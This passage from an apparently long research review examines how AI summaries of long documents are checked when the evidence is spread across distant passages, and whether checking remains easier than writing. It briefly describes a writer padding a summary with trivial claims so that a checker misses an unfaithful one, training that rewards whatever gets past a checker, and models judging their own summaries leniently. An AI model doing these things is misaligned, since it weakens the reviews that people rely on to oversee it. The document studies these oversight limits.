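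A fixed number of questions might check short summaries more thoroughly than long ones. In InFusE's test data, summaries of government reports average 15 sentences and those of preprints average 6. Seven questions about different sentences would cover all of an average preprint summary, but they would miss a single unfaithful sentence in an average summary of a government report 53% of the time.

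These correlations are also weak evidence of how well a checker judges single claims. The test seems to have ranked the 12 summarising systems by their average scores, because almost all the correlations for papers and reports are multiples of 1/66, and 12 systems form 66 pairs. A checker could rank systems well and still misjudge many sentences.

Evaluators examined 390 of the model's answers and found the substantive ones 99% accurate. About a quarter of the answers were "no answer" replies, and 12.5% of those were wrong because the source did contain the information. A checker that misses evidence in this way will reject a faithful claim.

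### Repeated search

A person can follow a chain of passages by searching again with what they found in the first result. If page 41 of the annual report has the heading "Section 4", a second search for "section 4" could find the note on page 88. A language model can do the same by writing a query, reading the results and deciding whether to search again. Researchers call this agentic retrieval.

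Du, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SagaScale*, compared it with a single search and with reading the whole text. Their test has 1,124 questions about 103 English and Chinese novels, which average more than 250,000 tokens. The single search returned three chunks of 512 tokens, chosen by embedding similarity. In the agentic version, the model could make up to eight such searches. The table gives the share of correct answers for the models with million-token context windows, which could read the novels in full:

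| Model | One search | Repeated search | Whole novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 52.9% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Average | 48.0% | 55.1% | 68.4% |

The tested models averaged 48.1% with one search, 55.8% with repeated search and 27.7% with the whole novel. The last figure is low because a novel that didn't fit in a model's context window counted as a failure. On questions where the novel did fit, reading all of it scored 4.4 points higher than repeated search and 10.9 points higher than one search.

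Repeated search seems most useful when the source is too long for the model or the model reads long texts poorly. GPT-4.1 mini did no better when given the whole novel. Claude Opus 4, which had a context window of only 200,000 tokens, scored 64.8% with repeated search, the highest of all the models using that method.

The researchers conclude that repeated search overcomes the limits of a single search. As evidence, they report that 72.6% of the questions no model had solved with one search were solved by at least one model using repeated search. This measure is generous because a question counts as solved if any one of 16 model configurations solves it. Eight searches can return about 12,000 tokens, compared with 1,500 for one, and the researchers did not test a single search that returned as much text. Some of the gain may therefore come from reading more text rather than from following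 links.

Knowing when to stop searching is difficult here too. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 48.8% with one search to 40.3% with several. Models that were less often wrong when they attempted an answer tended to do better at repeated search, with a rank correlation of 0.6. Du and colleagues suggest that overconfident models stop searching too soon. Such a model would probably stop at page 41 of the annual report. Accuracy also fell as the number of searches rose, though harder questions probably required more searches.

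*SagaScale* tests question answering rather than claim checking, and it does not record how far apart the evidence is. A checker that searches repeatedly would also need to look for passages that could overturn a claim, such as corrections and exceptions. There is less reason to look for these when answering a question.

### Training on claims that need several passages

Ordinary entailment data rarely teaches a model to combine evidence, because most examples have very short premises. The *MiniCheck* researchers therefore had language models generate documents in which each fact depends on two sentences:

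1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined.
3. GPT-4 writes a short document that includes all these sentences but does not state the conclusions.
4. GPT-4 writes another version without one of the sentences, so that the fact probably loses its support.

The claim "Revenue fell 5%" could be supported by two sentences, one giving the revenue for 2023 and the other for 2024. One document would contain both figures and a second document would contain only one, so a model could not learn to approve the claim just because part of the evidence was present. A second set of examples starts from real articles and removes one sentence at a time.

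The researchers trained their largest model on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 ordinary ones. Its balanced accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 59.9% for a version trained on the ordinary examples alone. Much of that difference came from the fixed threshold of 0.5. When they chose the best threshold for each dataset, the scores were 75.1% and 69.1%, so the model gained about 6 points from being better at separating faithful from unfaithful claims.

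The generated documents average 189 words and the extracts from real articles average 164, so the model learned to combine sentences that were already together in a short text. It is therefore better suited to checking claims against passages that another method has found and joined.

*CLIPPER* applies the idea to whole books. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked to write claims directly from a novel, only 27% of the claims the researchers checked were free of faults. Some of the explanations for the claims left out part of the evidence. One claim about Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* was about Ralph Paton being hidden in a nursing home, but its explanation did not cite the chapter that mentions the home.

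The researchers therefore had Claude outline each chapter first, which reduced a book to about a tenth of its length. Claude then chose two or three events from the outlines and wrote a true claim about them and a false version that changed a small detail. Half of the training claims combined events from at least two chapters, and the other half used events from only one. This procedure raised the share of faultless claims to 83%.

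Training on 16,000 claims about books of 90,000 tokens on average improved three small models. The table shows pair accuracy, where guessing gives 25%:

| Model | Own test, before | Own test, after | NoCha, before | NoCha, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 76.0% | 16.5% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.0% | 73.9% | 24.1% | 32.4% |
| ProLong 8B | 34.5% | 75.0% | 16.9% | 32.3% |

The gains on *CLIPPER*'s own test are large, but all three models remained only about 7 points above chance on NoCha. The researchers suggest that NoCha's human-written claims often depend on small details that a chapter outline leaves out.

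When ProLong trained on claims about stories averaging 742 tokens, it reached only 63.0% on the first test and 24.1% on NoCha, so the length of the training texts mattered. The researchers also trained one version only on claims that needed several chapters and another only on claims from single chapters. The single-chapter version scored about 4 points higher, even on claims that needed several chapters. The researchers attribute this to the limited reasoning ability of small models. Another possible explanation is that training mainly taught the models to find the right chapter in a long book, and that simpler claims taught this better. The result does not support the idea that training claims must have widely separated evidence.

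### Summaries with pointers to their evidence

The model that writes a summary can also record which passages each statement came from. If these records are complete, the checker can start with those few passages and does not have to search for evidence or read the whole source.

Droste, Harries and colleagues (2026) trained *sui-1*, a model with 24 billion parameters, to write summaries that cite their sources. A program gives every source sentence a unique tag, and the model places the matching tag after each statement. A language model judged the results on five criteria, and *sui-1* passed 84.2% of the checks, compared with 49.9% for the model it was built from.

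Most of the improvement was in following format rules and covering the main points. Both models scored 90.5% for avoiding unsupported facts, so adding pointers did not make the summaries more faithful by this measure. The evaluation also did not directly test whether the tagged sentences supported the statements. The filters for the training data confirmed that every tag existed in the source, removed examples with unevenly spread tags or long stretches without any, and penalised generic filler.

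Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, starts from single claims in the sources. For news stories covered by several articles, his system, CAMS, works as follows:

1. A language model breaks each article into claims and copies the words that support each one.
2. A program finds those words in the article, records their position and discards any claim whose quotation it can't locate.
3. The system groups equivalent claims from different articles and marks contradictions.
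4. The language model writes a summary from selected groups and ends each sentence with their identifiers.
5. An entailment model checks each sentence, and each fact within it, against the cited passages.

The fifth step joins the passages before judging them, so it can confirm a sentence that needs more than one.

Guan tested the pointers on 450 statements with support in at least two articles. CAMS found 64% of the supporting articles, compared with 38% for an earlier system that selects passages before writing. Without the grouping step, CAMS found only 31%. Always citing a second article would have found 57%, but only 55% of those citations would have been correct, compared with 75% for CAMS. However, the groups contain equivalent claims, so much of this test measures whether the system finds repetitions of a fact rather than two passages that each contain half of the evidence.

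Recording the evidence during writing works better than searching for it afterwards. When Guan's system searched for passages to cite in finished sentences, it found none for 11% of them. The rest had an average of 1.3 cited passages per claim, compared with 1.8 when the system recorded passages during writing. The later search tended to find one good match and miss the other passages that the sentence was based on.

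Pointers also save time. People took 9 seconds to check a claim from CAMS and 31 seconds to check one that cited a whole passage. Most of the saving came from citing shorter pieces of text, since the earlier system, which also cited short pieces, took 14 seconds. People judged 89% of the CAMS claims fully supported.

Guan notes that every sentence in the summary points to a real passage in a source, but the passage may not support the sentence. The system can misread a passage, fill in the wrong name or date, match a quotation to the wrong occurrence, or group claims that are not equivalent. The final entailment check can also fail.

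A more basic problem is that a summariser can cite only the evidence it used. If it missed the correction, it would cite pages 3 and 41 for "Revenue rose 30%". Both citations would be accurate, and a reader who checked only those pages would approve the claim. CAMS offers some protection because it looks for contradictions before writing. On a collection of conflicting news reports, its summaries presented both sides of 61% of the conflicts, compared with 22% for the earlier system. For a correction, though, giving both figures would be only a partial success, because one is no longer valid.

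### Checking level by level

Summarising in stages keeps the evidence for each step close together. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), with versions of GPT-3 that could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. The model summarised short sections of a book, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. Its input also included earlier summaries from the same level, which gave some context for later sections.

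People could then judge each summary against the text it was made from, without reading the whole book. The researchers estimate that collecting judgments on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much. Someone who doubts a fairly isolated fact in the final summary can trace it back through the levels of summaries to the original text.

When a book is summarized in stages, a summary made from earlier summaries can be faithful to them and still be wrong about the book. If a section summary gives a character the wrong motive, every summary built on it can repeat the error and still match its input. The error would show up only if someone compared that section summary with the original text.

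Such errors can build up over the four rounds of summarising that long books needed. If each round distorts a given fact 5% of the time, independently of the others, the fact reaches the final summary intact with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. A claim that combines two facts from distant parts of the book may depend on two separate chains of three rounds each, which meet only in the last round. The probability that all seven steps are sound is then 0.95⁷, or about 70%.

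Wu and colleagues found that further training on the lowest level generally improved people's ratings of the summaries one level up, which suggests that the quality of the first summaries affects the quality of those above them. They did not measure how often errors passed upward. They also report that the final summaries often left out important details or failed to reflect the broader context.

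Omissions are especially dangerous because they can make a claim unfaithful without an error at any step. Suppose a model summarises the annual report in sections:

- The summary of the section with page 3 gives revenue of 40 million for 2023.
- The summary of the section with page 41 gives revenue of 52 million for 2024.
- The summary of the section with page 88 leaves out the correction, which looks like a minor note.
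- The next summary combines the first two and reports that revenue rose 30%.

All four summaries would pass a check at every level, because each is faithful to the text it was made from, yet the final claim is unfaithful to the report. Source tags would not solve this. *sui-1* keeps its tags when it combines the summaries of a long document's parts, so a reader can go from the final version to the original sentences. Here the tags would lead to pages 3 and 41, because the note on page 88 was lost before the summaries were combined.

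## Whether non-local evidence makes checking as hard as writing

People supervise AI systems largely by judging what those systems produce, which works best when judging an output is easier than producing it. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) proposes that AI models help people with tasks that are hard to evaluate by pointing out flaws. This also depends on an easier judgment, because a person must be able to tell whether a reported flaw is real.

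Some computing tasks are much harder to solve than to check. One example is finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one can take a very long search, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) uses this example and proves that a language model can learn to recognise correct answers without becoming good at producing them.

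Non-local evidence might remove this advantage for summaries. The argument has three premises:

1. A writer has to take in the whole source to summarise it faithfully.
2. To check a claim with non-local evidence, a checker has to find and combine the same facts as the writer.
3. Finding and combining those facts is most of the work of writing.

If all three are true, the checker repeats most of the writer's work and saves little.

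### What the writer has to take in

A writer needs the whole source to decide what matters most in it, but can often write a faithful sentence after reading one page. Page 3 of the annual report is enough to write "Revenue was 40 million in 2023", provided no other page corrects the figure. A writer who is unsure whether 52 million is the final figure for 2024 can also leave it out. A checker has to judge every claim in the summary, including the difficult ones.

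Models leave a lot out of their summaries. In *FABLES*, Kim and colleagues report that readers complained of omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and in 65% to 85% of those by the other four models. But saying less did not guarantee faithfulness. Readers called 38.5% of the summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral vague or generic, and these were the two least faithful models.

The writer can also make checking harder by adding claims. Suppose a summary has 24 claims, one of them unfaithful, and a checker can examine only five, chosen at random. The checker will miss the unfaithful claim 79% of the time, or 90% if the writer adds 24 trivial but true claims. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) simulates such padding using claims from two fact-checking collections and a limited number of audits.

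Padding matters most when a model learns from the checker's verdicts, because training can reward whatever gets past the checker. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) therefore requires a verifier that is accurate, uses far fewer resources than producing an answer does, and is hard for a model in training to exploit. It argues that human raters and model judges fail the last requirement under enough pressure.

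### What the checker gains from the claim

The checker can use the claim to narrow the search. A writer with 100 figures could compare any of 4,950 pairs, but a checker needs only one pair to check "Revenue fell 5%". The checker also doesn't have to decide what is important or how to phrase it. The second premise is therefore too strong if it means the checker faces the same search as the writer.

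Even with a claim as a guide, finding the evidence can be difficult. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) tested this on AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web. A checker judged 39 claims twice, once with a small store of selected evidence and once with a full collection that contained every page cited for the claim. It judged 26 correctly with the selected evidence but only 13 with the full collection. Both contained the necessary pages, so much of the difficulty was in finding them among the others. However, this checker searched only once, and the sample is small. The uncertainty range for the drop in accuracy is 15 to 51 percentage points.

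Checking was also slow for people who already knew the source. The readers in *FABLES* took about 11 hours to check five summaries of a book, or roughly five and a half minutes per claim. They spent some of this time explaining their decisions and copying quotations.

### Short proofs and exhaustive searches

A writer who combines two distant facts can record where they are, so that the checker doesn't have to search for them. Similarly, the route given as the answer to a Hamiltonian cycle problem is also the proof, so the checker doesn't have to search for one.

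Recording the evidence moves some of the work from the checker to the writer. Guan's summariser, which cites short passages for each claim, costs about eight times as much as a single model call and adds 65 seconds of machine time per summary. Its pointers save a person 22 seconds per claim compared with citations of whole passages, so the time saved exceeds the added machine time once a person has checked three claims. If many people check the same summary, they all benefit from work the system did once.

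But some claims have no short proof. Confirming that a company has never paid a dividend usually requires searching the whole source, though one passage is enough to disprove it. Similarly, a single route can prove that a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, but no known type of short proof works for every network without one.

A model could search for passages that disprove a claim, so that a person would only have to judge the passages it found. Saunders and colleagues tested a version of this on topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a text. People wrote summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw, and other people found that flaw 45% of the time when they had a model's criticisms and 27% of the time when they didn't. The texts were only 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, so the experiment is weak evidence about cases where the relevant passages are hundreds of pages apart.

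If such a model finds no dividend payment, that is only weak evidence that none exists, because the model may have missed one. It may also detect a problem but be unable to explain it. In the same study, the models were better at recognising flawed summaries than at describing the flaws, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. If a model gives a verdict without a supporting passage, the supervisor still has to search for the evidence.

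### What reading the source costs

The *FABLES* summaries have an average of about 24 claims, and the books average about 121,000 tokens. The amount of text a checker must read depends on how it handles those claims:

| Method | Calculation | Source tokens read | Equivalent readings of the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each claim against the whole book | 24 × 121,000 | 2,904,000 | 24 |
| All claims in one reading | 1 × 121,000 | 121,000 | 1 |
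| Four passages of 256 tokens per claim | 24 × 4 × 256 | 24,576 | 0.2 |
| Passages for 23 claims, whole book for one | 23 × 1,024 + 121,000 | 144,552 | 1.2 |

These figures exclude the cost of building a search index, which also requires a program to process the book once but is usually much cheaper.

Writing a summary takes about one reading of the book, so checking every claim separately takes about 24 times as much reading. Checking with a model also costs much more than writing. Claude 3 Opus's summaries cost $64.60, or about $2.50 per book. Using the same model to check 723 claims against whole books cost $1,070, or $1.48 per claim. At that rate, checking a summary of 24 claims costs about $36, or 14 times as much as writing it, even though the seven books used for checking were about a fifth shorter than average. For GPT-4 Turbo, checking cost 13 times as much as writing. Human checking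 cost $40 per summary, but the readers had already read the books for pleasure.

*DEER* (2025), which evaluates long reports written by AI agents, reduced the tokens needed for checking by more than 80% by retrieving only relevant chunks, with no loss of accuracy. Its final system checks claims in batches of 20, using the two most relevant chunks of about 1,000 tokens each. It costs $0.95 per 1,000 claims and is 77% accurate on the original test set.

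However, one "never" claim can cancel the saving, as the last row of the table shows, because the checker then has to read the whole book. It can check the other claims in the same reading, so further "never" claims add almost nothing to the amount of source text it reads. Ordinary claims raise the same problem, because a passage elsewhere in the book might correct them, and strictly ruling that out also takes a full search.

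Judging a summary instead of writing one also saves little, because most of the text involved is input. In a test on 181 mathematics problems, *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that GPT-4o used an average of 483 tokens when it solved the problems itself and 193 when it judged a smaller model's answers. Both methods were equally successful. The *FABLES* summaries average 594 tokens, about 0.5% of the length of a book, so a checker that still reads the book saves very little by not writing the summary. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) likewise notes that verification can account for most of the compute a system uses, since each verifier has to process both the problem and the proposed answer.

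### Checking all the claims together

A single reading is useful only if the checker can handle many claims at once. Evidence from a related task is encouraging. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find factual errors in peer-review comments on scientific papers. Some of these comments wrongly claim that a paper lacks something, so checking them can require searching the whole paper.

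The scores below are for GPT-5.5 on reviews of language-processing papers. Each score is the chance that the model rates a correct comment above a mistaken one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Score | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each comment separately, with reasoning | 63.2% | 100% |
| Each comment separately, without reasoning | 49.3% | 49.9% |
| All comments on a paper by one reviewer together, without reasoning | 67.8% | 7.7% |

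Checking the comments together was cheaper and more accurate. This may be because seeing a whole review helps a model decide which comments are most doubtful, but the experiment did not establish the reason. The papers had a median length of only 8,500 tokens, so the result may not hold for books.

The costs already allow for reuse of the paper. Some services store a source after a model has processed it and charge less when the model uses it again. If each reuse costs a tenth of the normal price, checking 24 claims separately against a 121,000-token book costs the equivalent of:

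121,000 × (1 + 23 × 0.1) = 399,300 tokens

That costs as much as 3.3 full-price readings instead of 24. A person who has finished a book can likewise check five summaries without rereading it.

Another option is to check with a cheaper model. In Song and colleagues' own method, a language model rewrites each comment as explicit statements without seeing the paper. A second model, which outputs only a probability, then checks each statement against the paper. The method scored 63.0% when the rewriting step used reasoning, at about half the cost of having GPT-5.5 check each comment separately. The second model costs $0.042 per million tokens, so 2.9 million tokens would cost about 12 cents. But it read at most 24,000 tokens of a paper, about a fifth of an average *FABLES* book. A whole novel would have to be split into chunks, and scoring those chunks separately could again miss evidence that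 is spread across them.

Without pointers, a checker that needs the whole source can therefore reduce its reading to about the writer's level, but not below it unless it uses a cheaper model or a stored source. The third premise is true of the reading, but it is less convincing for the whole task. The writer also has to choose the content and find connections that no one has pointed out, so writing can be harder than checking even when both take the same amount of reading.

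### When the same models write and check

Several studies have tested the same models as both writers and judges of summaries, but none separates claims with local evidence from claims with non-local evidence. They show whether models can judge summaries at all, but not whether judging is still easier than writing when the evidence is non-local.

Saunders and colleagues came closest to measuring writing and judging on one scale. Each model wrote two summaries and chose the one it thought less likely to have flaws. Its choice would beat a fresh summary by the same model 50% of the time if it chose at random, and 75% of the time if it always chose the better one. The chosen summaries were consistently better than average, so the models could recognise some flaws they had not avoided. This is an advantage for judging, though even a mediocre judge would produce some improvement. The models trained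 mostly on texts of under 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for distant evidence.

Skill at writing and skill at judging seem to be related. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested four models as both writers and judges of summaries, and found a correlation of 0.71 between their overall scores in the two roles. (This is a different Min from the author of *When Absence Is Evidence*.) But in English, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the most faithful summaries of the four, while Qwen 2.5's judgments of faithfulness agreed best with people's. The writing scores are percentages and the judging scores are correlations, so comparing them cannot show which task is harder.

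Searching the source may be a large part of the difficulty for people. In the same study, annotators' agreement was 0.58 when they judged whether a summary sentence was faithful to a document, and 0.79 when they judged whether it contained a given fact. The first task requires searching the document, while the second requires comparing two short texts. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as the types of error involved.

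Newer models judge faithfulness fairly well but tend to rate their own summaries leniently. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) used five models both to write summaries and to judge them. GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen agreed with people in 73% to 83% of faithfulness comparisons. Including each model's ratings of its own summaries narrowed the faithfulness gap between human and model summaries for all five models.

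A model that overlooks the correction on page 88 when it writes could also easily overlook it again when it checks. Claude 3 Opus caught none of the unfaithful claims in its own *FABLES* summaries, but the test covered only seven of the books, and readers marked only about a dozen of its claims as unfaithful in the whole dataset. Different checkers can partly make up for each other's mistakes. Song and colleagues combined two methods that scored 67.8% and 69.0% separately and raised the score to 71.5%.

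Judging can still lead to better summaries. In *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a summary, rates it and revises it if any rating is too low. People preferred the revised summaries in 89% of cases. But in a single round of revision, the model reads the source four times, to write, rate, revise and rate again. The summaries might improve because of these extra readings rather than because judging is easier than writing. Saunders and colleagues had found that revising without criticism, then picking the best of several attempts, worked at least as well as revising in response to criticism.

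Outside summarisation, judging an answer is not always easier for models than producing one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews an earlier test in which Qwen-2 was no better at judging answers to factual questions than at answering them, and another study in which models could perform some tasks better than they could check them.

A direct test would have a model write two versions of a single sentence about a long source, instead of two whole summaries, and choose the more faithful one. People would record the evidence set for each version. If choosing improved faithfulness much less for sentences with non-local evidence than for those with local evidence, the distance between pieces of evidence would be reducing the advantage of judging over writing. The test would also need to match the sentences for difficulty, because claims with scattered evidence are more likely to require an inference.
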